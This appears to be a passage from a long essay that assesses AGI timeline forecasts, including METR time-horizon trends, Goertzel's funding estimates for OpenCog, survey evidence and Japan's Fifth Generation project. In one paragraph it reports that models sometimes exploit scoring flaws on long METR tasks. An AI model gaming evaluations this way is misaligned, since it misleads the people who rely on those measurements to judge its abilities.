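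This is a much better basis for a date than DeepMind's game results or the OpenCog plan, because it rests on many measurements of one quantity over several years. But it gives a date only for reaching a task length, and the forecaster has to add the claim that this length amounts to AGI. In early 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* made such a claim and suggested a median of three years to AGI. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been raising the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so once that share was large. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's original study revealed little about AGI, except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong.

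### Objections and what remains of the trend

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that success half the time is a low standard when the main weakness of language models is unreliability. METR's horizons for 80% success are much shorter, at around four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but they have grown at about the same rate. METR expects the same for higher success rates, but has not measured them because that would require many more very short tasks. If k is 1 and the curve holds that far, a model with a 16-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes.

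The human times are another weak point. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Another METR analysis (2026) suggests that noise in the times could inflate the best models' horizons, and that the correction would be perhaps 30% and possibly as much as 60%. Metavert reports that reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours, a sign that models sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring.

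These errors affect the horizons more than the speed of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At one doubling every 129 days, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of growth, which a forecaster can tolerate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a more damaging error. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

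The difficulty of a task for a model also does not rise evenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as those that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The growth in time horizons from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly in the easier range and took 21 months, while the growth from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 was mostly in the harder range and took 14 months. Fithian's correction therefore makes recent progress look faster.

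The most serious objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR largely agrees. It compares the times to those of a new hire who knows nothing about the project, and it has found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or scoring is broader.

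By late 2026 companies had started to publish results from their own work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

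At lower standards of reliability, OpenAI's agents improved quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often they completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they completed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with METR's trend but does not confirm a doubling time as short as 129 days. The agents seem to have become much better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming equally dependable on short ones. A date projected from METR's trend is therefore an estimate of when models can complete tasks of a given length under good conditions, and they will do such tasks dependably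 only later.

### The programming tests of 2014

A critic set Friedenbach two programming tests, which were to write FizzBuzz from an English description and to compete in a programming contest. Language models passed both within eight years.

Language models had passed the test of writing programs from a description by 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model further trained on public code. They gave it English descriptions of 164 small programs, most of them harder than FizzBuzz. Codex wrote a correct program on its first attempt for 29% of them, while GPT-3 solved none.

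DeepMind's AlphaCode passed the contest test in February 2022, ranking near the middle on average in simulated entries to ten online programming contests with more than 5,000 participants each. It generated a huge number of programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the example cases, a method no human contestant could use. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals for university teams under the contest's rules, while the best human team solved 11.

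The critic had thought that machines would need at least twenty years to program like people. They did so in programming contests after 11 years. It is less clear whether they can do a programmer's whole job, which includes understanding large existing systems. OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the software that runs its models.

There is little reason to think Friedenbach was right instead, because the models that passed the tests learned to program by reading human text, while his design left language out.

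### Mathematics and AI research

The mathematical results of 2026 went far beyond anything in the 2014 discussion. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many considered the most important open problem in mathematics. A computer has checked every step in the proof language Lean. Zvi reports that the first version of the Lean proof ran to 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, AI also helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years.

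Success in both contests and research mathematics is good evidence of breadth, since the same general models also write essays and answer medical questions. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because mathematics and programming are the two fields where a computer can check an answer. This lets developers train models on as many problems as they need and discard the wrong answers.

AI research is a harder test, because it mixes programming with decisions about what to try. In November METR reported on its 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) says that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez, though Anthropic removed much of the supporting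 evidence from the public version. Employees who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overestimate the gain, or most of it does not carry through to the finished model.

This is the closest anyone has come so far to the seed AI that Friedenbach and Yudkowsky imagined. But human researchers still direct the work, and it began with models that were already broad and very expensive to train, not with a small program. Forecasters have reason to think this feedback could speed up the trend, and reason to expect the limit on reinforcement learning to slow it.

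### Open-ended, physical and reliable work

Some of METR's November tasks required judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Another METR experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared what people and agents achieved for the same money. METR's very uncertain estimate was that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the best two of six models gained about 1% and 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% at the estimated rate. The agents were good value only for small budgets, because their progress slowed sooner. These were mid-2026 models,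 and newer ones may do better.

Ordinary office work also remains difficult for AI. In April 2026, AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). That autumn, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

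Unreliability explains part of this gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. Users then have to check everything, which can use up much of the time the agent saved. Models can also misjudge the task. Zvi found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

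Neither these tests nor METR's horizons cover physical work. When METR compared different fields in 2025, it found that Tesla's self-driving software was improving at a rate equivalent to one doubling about every 20 months, several times slower than models were improving at software tasks. Text about driving is plentiful, but a car must react correctly to every unusual situation on the road, and a mistake can kill somebody. A forecaster whose definition of AGI includes physical skills would therefore need a separate trend for them.

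### Goertzel's judgement on scaling

In 2020 Goertzel said that scaling up narrow methods "just isn't gonna work" and that GPT-3 was not on a path to AGI. Anyone who took this as a forecast would have expected language models to stall well short of their current abilities. In May 2026 he told Shapira that language models could write essays, do mathematics, work out new physics theories and control robots.

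Marcus still rejects the idea that scale is all developers need. As evidence he cited roughly 600,000 lines of code accidentally released from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He described the code as full of complicated methods that combine neural networks with symbolic techniques, and he attributes much of the recent progress to such tools. History partly supports his claims, because instruction training, reinforcement learning and tools all contributed a lot, and none of these requires a larger network.

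But the surrounding software cannot account for most of the gain. In January METR tested several models on the same tasks with two systems for running agents. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of nine minutes with one system and six with the other. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had horizons of 289 and 270 minutes, which are 30 to 45 times as long. Changing the system made only a modest difference. The improvement between models comes from the trained network, though some of it is due to better training methods rather than scale.

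Goertzel now thinks that language models are bad at checking their reasoning against observed reality, which is partly why they make things up. He says they also remember events and facts poorly, and can lose track within a long session. Developers freeze the weights after training, whereas a brain keeps changing as it is used. He also considers the models uncreative, and says they recombine their training data in a shallow way. He thinks companies neglect creativity because they can automate much of the economy without it. Companies have added external memory and programs that check proofs or run code, but he doubts that these are enough.

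He has a good case on continual learning, since even the agents that did well in unfamiliar text games could learn only by keeping written records. His view of creativity is harder to defend now that Claude and Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which they did six months after the interview. Even with an expert's help, shallow recombination seems unlikely to have solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. However, the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but many were not very original.

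Goertzel has also softened his position. He places himself between critics who consider language models a dead end and people who think enlarging them will be nearly enough, and he calls them a potentially "quite valuable component" of an AGI. If he is right, GPT-3 was on a path to AGI after all, though scaling alone would not have reached it.

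## The 25-million-dollar budget and what funding could speed up

The companies behind the leading language models have spent far more than Goertzel asked for. In 2010 he thought $25 million would pay for fast progress towards human-level AGI with the CogPrime design. Friedenbach named no sum in 2014, but his shorter dates also assumed that a lack of money was holding AGI back.

### What the $25 million would buy

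Goertzel's costing was mostly a wage bill. He listed the smallest team that he thought could make reasonably fast progress:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| AI programming | 10 |
| Making OpenCog run efficiently on many machines | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Building a virtual world | 5 |
| System administration, testing, project management and documentation | 5 |
| Goertzel, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager | 3 |
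| Total | 33 |

Thirty-three people would cost about $4.3 million a year, at an average of $130,000 each including overheads. Goertzel rounded this up to $5 million, which left about $700,000 for hardware and an office. The total over five years is $25 million. He thought it would rise to $35 million in Silicon Valley and could fall to $10 million in a cheaper country with more local staff.

Goertzel expected the $25 million to produce an "AGI toddler". He guessed it would take five years, but said it could take three, or seven or eight. At $5 million a year, that is $15 million to $40 million. An adult system would take more time and money. He told a reader that getting from the toddler to a Nobel-winning scientist might not take much longer, but he gave no estimate. He was more confident that even a slow project would make such obvious progress within three to five years that other funders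 would want to continue it. The $25 million would therefore pay for a demonstration, which he expected to attract the remaining funding.

In a 2008 forum comment, he wrote that $10 million a year for a decade, or $100 million in total, would be ample to find out with reasonable certainty whether the OpenCog design was adequate for human-level AGI. He added that $1.5 million a year might be enough for "amazing results" within three years, given great care and not too much bad luck. He thought volunteers might reach the end goal with no funding, though he considered this a particularly difficult path.

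The estimated effort to build the toddler also grew. The 2010 plan called for 33 people over five years, or 165 person-years. In December 2013, Goertzel proposed a team of 80 and expected a similar milestone after five years, which is 400 person-years if all of them started at once. The later toddler was meant to do more, but three years of work on OpenCog should have reduced what was left. By 2020 he was asking only for "reasonable funding", at least in the interview that Mind Matters summarised.

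### How much time money can save

Friedenbach's forecast implies that funding could cut the wait by 75% to 80%, from 10–20 years to 2–5. But some of that reduction comes from his simplified design. For publicly known designs he gave five years, a quarter to a half of the unfunded time, and that would produce only a seed AI.

Whether such a saving is possible depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a project would take one team ten years. Any number of teams can share six years of the work, but the other four consist of steps that each need the result of the step before. With n times the staff, the project takes

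T = 4 + 6/n

years. Ten times the staff would finish in 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years, and unlimited money would still leave four. Computer scientists know the same calculation as Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program.

The formula assumes that people can join a project without slowing it down, but Fred Brooks, who had led development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop working to train the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the number of people. OpenCog's six programmers in Hong Kong formed 15 pairs, whereas a team of 33 has 528.

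The last column of the table adds a delay of a tenth of a year to the whole project for each extra team, a figure chosen purely for illustration.

| Staff | Years, if coordination is free | Team-years to pay for | Years, if each extra team adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 team | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 teams | 7 | 14 | 7.1 |
| 5 teams | 5.2 | 26 | 5.6 |
| 10 teams | 4.6 | 46 | 5.5 |
| 20 teams | 4.3 | 86 | 6.2 |
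| 60 teams | 4.1 | 246 | 10 |

Adding a second team saves three years and requires only four more team-years. Going from five teams to ten saves about seven months at best and requires another 20 team-years. In the last column, the project is quickest with about eight teams, and with 60 it takes as long as with one.

Goertzel wanted at least half of his team to have worked on OpenCog or Novamente before, because otherwise training would take too much time. This limits what money can do in the early years, since the team can be at most twice as large as the number of available people with that experience.

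Nobody knew how long the parts of CogPrime that had to be done in sequence would take. For example, OpenCog's developers had to connect PLN to the attention system and see whether its searches improved before they could decide what to change. If the searches did not improve, their next task would be one nobody had planned. Friedenbach's five-year estimate would be right only if all such steps, including the unplanned ones, could be finished in that time.

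Money can sometimes shorten the sequential part too. Suppose there are five ways to fix a reasoning method, each takes a year to try, and exactly one works. One team that tries them in random order needs three years on average. Five teams working at once need one year, and the sponsor pays for five team-years instead of three. This works only if the researchers can list the five ways in advance. More computing power helps as well, since an experiment that takes a month on one machine may take a day on 30. Developers of language models have relied heavily on both methods, but Goertzel's budget included little money for either. It paid for one design, and he thought existing computers were good enough to run it.

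### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel had already asked other researchers what difference funding would make. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Eight came from companies and independent research organisations, one was a nonprofit administrator, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

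Survey respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident it would be reached. They then repeated the estimates assuming massive funding.

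AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a group that studies forecasts about AI, gives median dates for AI passing the Turing test of 2020 (10% chance), 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%). When some respondents asked which version of the test to assume, the organisers suggested an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute test.

Massive funding moved these dates by only a few years. If "a few" means five, that is a 16% cut to the 31 years from 2009 to 2040, far less than Friedenbach's 75% to 80%.

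Some questionnaires misprinted the figure in the funding question as $1 billion a year instead of $100 billion. The answers therefore mix responses to both figures, and the average shift does not measure the effect of either. The mistake matters less for judging Goertzel's plan, because even one year at $1 billion would have paid for his five-year budget 40 times over.

Many of the doubtful respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, who did not require huge sums. One argued that researchers would build AGI with tools developed from earlier ones, and that these tools would take time to mature even in a crash programme. This argument corresponds to the sequential part of the model. Others thought massive funding would suppress dissenting views, or slow the field down by turning scholars towards administration and making money. Several preferred modest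 grants to many groups with different approaches, and pointed to well-funded programmes that had pursued a single approach and failed.

Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts "very likely sincere" because the respondents were the people who would gain most from extra money. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a researcher with an unusual design might expect a $100 billion programme to choose somebody else's, and many respondents did fear that funders would spend the money badly.

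The sample was small, and people who attend AGI conferences are probably more optimistic about AGI than other AI researchers. That makes the result more awkward for Goertzel, because even this group, most of whom shared his preference for designs that combine several methods, did not think money was the main obstacle. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version, reports in its abstract that the experts were especially sceptical of concentrating funding on relatively few approaches, whereas Goertzel was asking for $25 million for a single approach.

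The respondents seem to have thought of money mainly as a way to hire researchers, and they said little about buying computing power. That now looks like a serious omission, though it doesn't prove their dates wrong. A sponsor with $100 billion in 2009 could have bought an enormous number of processors, but would have had to wait for someone to work out what to run on them. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that people could have made much better chips if they had really tried in 1995. Shapira granted that a real effort might have shortened the timeline by a few years, which is about what the survey found.

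### What OpenCog and its successors raised

For most of OpenCog's first decade, Goertzel had far less than $5 million a year. In 2010 he expected to be able to pay a handful of full-time staff for two years. Some graduate students at Xiamen University were also applying OpenCog to robots.

This changed in December 2017, when his new company, SingularityNET, sold digital tokens to the public. SingularityNET was building a marketplace where people and programs could buy and sell AI services, using the tokens as currency. The sale raised $36 million in about a minute. According to the press release printed by FinSMEs (2017), would-be buyers had asked for $361 million of tokens, and the company capped each buyer's contribution. In a short note on his website, *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding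 behind my AGI visions".

The $25 million of 2010 was worth about $28 million by then, so the sale raised more than his whole budget. The later sums were also large by OpenCog's standards:

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | $36 million raised | The AI marketplace and related work |
| Undated | $25 million agreement with an investment firm | AI for cryptocurrency finance |
| July 2024 | $53 million investment announced | Computing hardware for AGI research |
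| February 2025 | Over $1 million in grants | 16 outside projects related to AGI |

These amounts cannot simply be added up, because SingularityNET may have planned to buy the hardware with money or tokens it already had, and much of the funding was for other things. Weights & Biases' *SingularityNET & SingularityDAO Raise $25 Million To Bring AI To Blockchain* describes the agreement with LDA Capital as a way to bring AI into decentralised finance. The company's attention was also divided. In the summer of 2022, when SingularityNET (2022) published a review of the previous year's finances, its other news included a partnership to build a virtual world devoted to enlightenment, longevity research with unusually long-lived flies, and an agent for Minecraft.

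The 2024 announcement came closest to direct spending on AGI. Data Center Dynamics reported that half of the $53 million would go into a first phase, including a modular supercomputer for AGI research. The announcement doesn't show that the money was spent, but even the first half would exceed Goertzel's entire 2010 budget of $25 million. The grants were much smaller. Knowles (2025), in *SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants*, lists neuro-symbolic systems and quantum computing among the topics, and the average project received a little over $60,000, enough to employ one person for about half a year at Goertzel's 2010 rate.

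SingularityNET gained resources, but also some instability, when it formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in March 2024. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that Ocean later left abruptly because it wanted an independent token. When Shapira interviewed Goertzel in May 2026, the alliance's tokens had a total market value of $541 million. That figure included tokens held by everyone, so it was not money available for research. But SingularityNET had kept some tokens from the original sale, which it could use to pay developers.

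In November 2025, nearly eight years after the token sale, the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance released Hyperon Alpha 1, a framework in which developers could experiment with neural networks, logic and evolutionary learning. In 2010, Goertzel had allowed at most eight years for the toddler. Six months after the release, he said that his team had spent three years on the infrastructure, which now basically worked, and had begun to rebuild a couple of decades of AGI prototypes on it.

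The $36 million was not a fair test of the 2010 plan. The plan required about 30 people working full-time on CogPrime, and SingularityNET also had a marketplace to build. But a lack of money is a weaker excuse after 2017, because Goertzel controlled a company that had raised more than he once said he needed, and its managers chose to spend part of the money on other products. Three years after the sale, he again named a lack of funds as a main obstacle.

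He was still looking for money in 2026. He told Shapira that the work needed "a lot more compute" and more people, and that he was starting a venture called OpenBGI, with a commercial and a nonprofit arm, to raise funds. He hoped to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic without raising as much money, by using volunteer programmers and the spare capacity of people's phones and laptops.

Goertzel seemed most pleased with OmegaCLAW, which was cheap to build. It is an agent that connects a language model to the AtomSpace, so it can remember what it did, why, and for whom. Goertzel had estimated that it would need only a few hundred lines of code, and Patrick Hammer, a SingularityNET researcher, wrote it. Goertzel said it was the first practical system in his AGI career from which far more capability "popped out" than he thought he had put in. He acknowledged that it was piggybacking on language models,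 so the companies that trained those models had paid most of the cost.

### DeepMind and OpenAI in their first five years

DeepMind and OpenAI show what a new AGI project could do with somewhat more money than Goertzel wanted. DeepMind reportedly raised about $50 million from investors between 2010 and its sale to Google in January 2014. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015, but the company has since said it received only about $130 million in donations. Microsoft agreed in 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

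| Project | Money | Results after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's 2010 plan | $25 million | An AGI toddler (planned) |
| DeepMind, 2010–2015 | About $50 million, then Google's support | A method that learned 49 Atari games; a program that beat a professional Go player |
| OpenAI, 2015–2020 | About $130 million, then part of Microsoft's $1 billion | A team of programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2; GPT-3 |

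By these standards, Goertzel's budget was low but not absurd. OpenAI's donations averaged about $26 million a year over five years, roughly five times the yearly amount he wanted. Yet neither laboratory had built an AI with a toddler's abilities after five years, though both could hire some of the best researchers in the field. The 2010 estimate is plausible only if CogPrime was a far more efficient approach than either of theirs.

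DeepMind did carry out the other half of Goertzel's plan, because within about three years it had used its Atari program to persuade a rich company to pay for the rest. Goertzel had complained in 2010 that a potential donor would not read a 900-page book, and that the AI expert at the donor's local university would probably say human-level AI was centuries away. Investors did not have to read anything to understand a program that taught itself to play Breakout.

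The laboratories also divided their money differently. In 2017 OpenAI spent nearly $8 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses and more than Goertzel's whole budget for a year. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, while its revenue was about $13 billion a year. At that price per gigawatt, the $25 million would buy about half a megawatt. OpenAI's commitment runs over many years and will also serve paying customers, so not all of it is spending on research.

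In 2010, Goertzel joked that investors who read Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI would start worrying about it in about 2025. He later said they started a few years earlier, after seeing ChatGPT.

It is hard to tell how much of AI's recent progress was caused by companies' spending. Companies spent more because language models already worked, so progress also led to spending. Goertzel made a similar point when Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to reach AGI in 2029. He answered that people invest heavily in a technology only after it has been shown to work in practice, and that Kurzweil's curves already included this pattern.

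That answer weakens the claim about funding. If the curves include the usual rush of money, Kurzweil already assumed the present boom in his forecast, and it is no evidence that an earlier boom would have worked. If the boom is much bigger than usual, it should have brought the date forward, but Goertzel still gives 2029.

Language models have made it more credible that funding could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence. Once developers had a method that improved predictably with more computing power, they could make progress by spending more, in a way that nobody could in 2010. Some steps still have to happen in order, since developers must build a data centre before they can train a model in it, and study that model before they know how best to train the next. Friedenbach made the stronger claim that money alone would have been enough in 2014 because the designs already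 existed.

### Making a funding forecast testable

Goertzel's forecasts from 2006 and 2008 depended on funding, so they could not be proven wrong as long as he could say that nobody had provided it.

The funding condition can also change in hindsight. It was $25 million for one team in 2010, "reasonable funding" in 2020, and a real effort by the whole species by 2026. Each condition may have been sincere, but a forecaster who decides afterwards how much was enough can always choose a sum that nobody paid. The milestone can be just as open to interpretation, since the 2010 plan included "amazing progress" in three to five years, and people who like a project will usually judge its progress favorably.

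Other developers make similar forecasts. Peter Voss, who runs a small company with its own AGI design, wrote that his biggest challenge by far was the size of his team. In *The Secret is Out*, he said he had clearly identified tasks for about 50 more people, who could reach the goal within 18 to 24 months. That is 75 to 100 person-years, or $10 million to $13 million at Goertzel's 2010 rate. Because Voss gave a number of people and a deadline, a sponsor who hired the 50 could tell whether he had missed it. He also described a milestone that outsiders could examine, a system able to teach itself science and engineering to graduate level. But he too believed that the remaining work was a list of known tasks, and Brooks would have objected that someone had to train the 50 newcomers.

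Goertzel's 2010 plan contained nearly everything needed for a proper test. He could have written that if a sponsor spent at least $5 million a year on CogPrime alone, with about 30 full-time staff, he was 80% sure of building a system with a toddler's abilities within eight years. Independent examiners would have chosen the tasks and compared the system with three-year-old children. Money spent on a marketplace or a customer's project would not have counted towards the $5 million, and the forecast would no longer have applied if the sponsor stopped paying after two years. He would also have needed to give a date for reaching the same goal without the sponsor, because the difference between the two dates is the time the funding is supposed to save.

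Even then, a single project could test only one of the two dates, because nobody can see how it would have gone with a different budget. Forecasts for smaller sums would help. A sponsor could have paid five programmers for a year to run the missing comparison of PLN, MOSES and the two combined. At $130,000 per programmer, that would have cost $650,000, less than 3% of the full budget. Goertzel thought that tests of a partly built system revealed little, so he and the sponsor would have had to agree beforehand on a result that would make them stop.

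## Earlier predictions and well-funded ten-year programmes

Many people besides Friedenbach and Goertzel have predicted when AGI would arrive, and governments and companies have funded long programmes with comparable aims. The outcomes of those predictions and programmes help in judging how realistic Friedenbach's dates are.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

On LessWrong, Friedenbach cited a study of earlier AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It drew on 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

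Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer in a group. Phrases such as "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date, so he had to decide from the context. By his rules, Friedenbach's forecast of 10 to 20 years counts as 15 years, or 2029.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The pattern was similar among the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

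Predictions made in 1970 and 2010 that AGI is 20 years away cannot both be right, and if people keep giving the same wait, they are probably not learning much from the progress in between. Muehlhauser suggested that people with no real idea say 10 to 50 years because a sooner date seems implausible without a clear path and a later one seems overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart of predictions, he thought the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year, much like Goertzel's own dates before 2024. Still, finding a third of the predictions in one ten-year band is only weak evidence that people habitually give the same wait.

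Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

They expected poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who predicts AGI may wait decades for a single result.

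### The spreadsheet error

Friedenbach's case for personal study over surveys relied on the finding that experts and non-experts gave similar predictions. Katja Grace, who worked on AI Impacts' study of the same data, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this finding was a mistake. She noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. One of its eight columns on how people had arrived at their predictions, "expert authority", had 62 entries, exactly the number of experts in the study. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the comparison was wrong.

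The label "expert" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement and laypeople who relied on experts. An expert who built a model could therefore be classed as a non-expert, as Goertzel was. The journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert, and Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. The last column of the table gives median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which used an edited version of the same collection.

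| Predictor's field | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI research | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI research | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Other | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

These are small groups. Armstrong's percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 54% probably means seven out of 13.

After the correction, the predictions still differ widely, and they still tend to favour dates 10 to 25 years away, except those made by people outside AI and futurism. The resemblance between failed predictions and later ones did not depend on the misread column, though AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) treats it as only weak evidence that forecasters ignore what they learn. The correction does remove the support for the claim that expertise makes no difference.

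Friedenbach could not have known about the error in 2014, but without the faulty comparison he had much less reason to prefer personal study to a survey. His advice may even be risky, because in the new figures the people who had studied AGI most closely gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did.

### Why people who build AGI expect it sooner

Suppose two equally well-informed students disagree about AGI, with one expecting it in 20 years and the other in 100. The first is more likely to make a career of it, so the field will fill up with optimists even if students' estimates are right on average. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this argument to AI researchers, and more strongly to the smaller group who work on AGI. *The Quality of Expertise*, a paper in *Management Science*, makes the same point about experts in general, since people rarely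 choose to research a question unless they think doing so will be fruitful.

A commenter on *Will AGI surprise the world?* proposed averaging the estimates of several people who followed Friedenbach's procedure. Averaging helps when their errors differ but does not remove errors they share, and people willing to spend years reading OpenCog's code probably share some optimism about it.

Publication also biases the record toward short timelines. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has an urgent reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has a reason to print it, while someone who expects it in a century may never mention the subject. The people who collect predictions can add to this bias. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing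 test by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. The original collection of predictions included only Kurzweil's side.

AI Impacts estimated that publication bias makes the median predicted date less than ten years too early, and that selection bias accounts for a difference of at most about 20 years between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. Surveys reduce publication bias because people can answer them without having a message to promote. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) also reduces selection bias by surveying AI researchers at large.

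Applying both corrections in full would move the middle of Friedenbach's range from 2029 to the late 2050s. That is probably too large a shift, because AI Impacts could not rule out that AGI researchers gave earlier dates because they knew more, and the language models of 2026 make 2033 look more plausible than 2051. In 2014, a cautious reader could have extended Friedenbach's range by a few decades without ruling out its early years.

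### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress through "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs new insights. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but they cannot schedule an insight. Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Friedenbach's dates for achieving AGI with funding assumed that only grind remained.

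The Fifth Generation project, which Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched in 1982, was a similar mixture of engineering and unsolved research. The ministry wanted computers that would reason from stored knowledge. The jacket of a 1983 book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck made larger claims, describing machines that could make judgements and understand speech, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

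*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) describes a narrower official target, a prototype with about a thousand processors that would make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second. The plan allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the prototype, and the ministry later added a year for evaluation and improvements.

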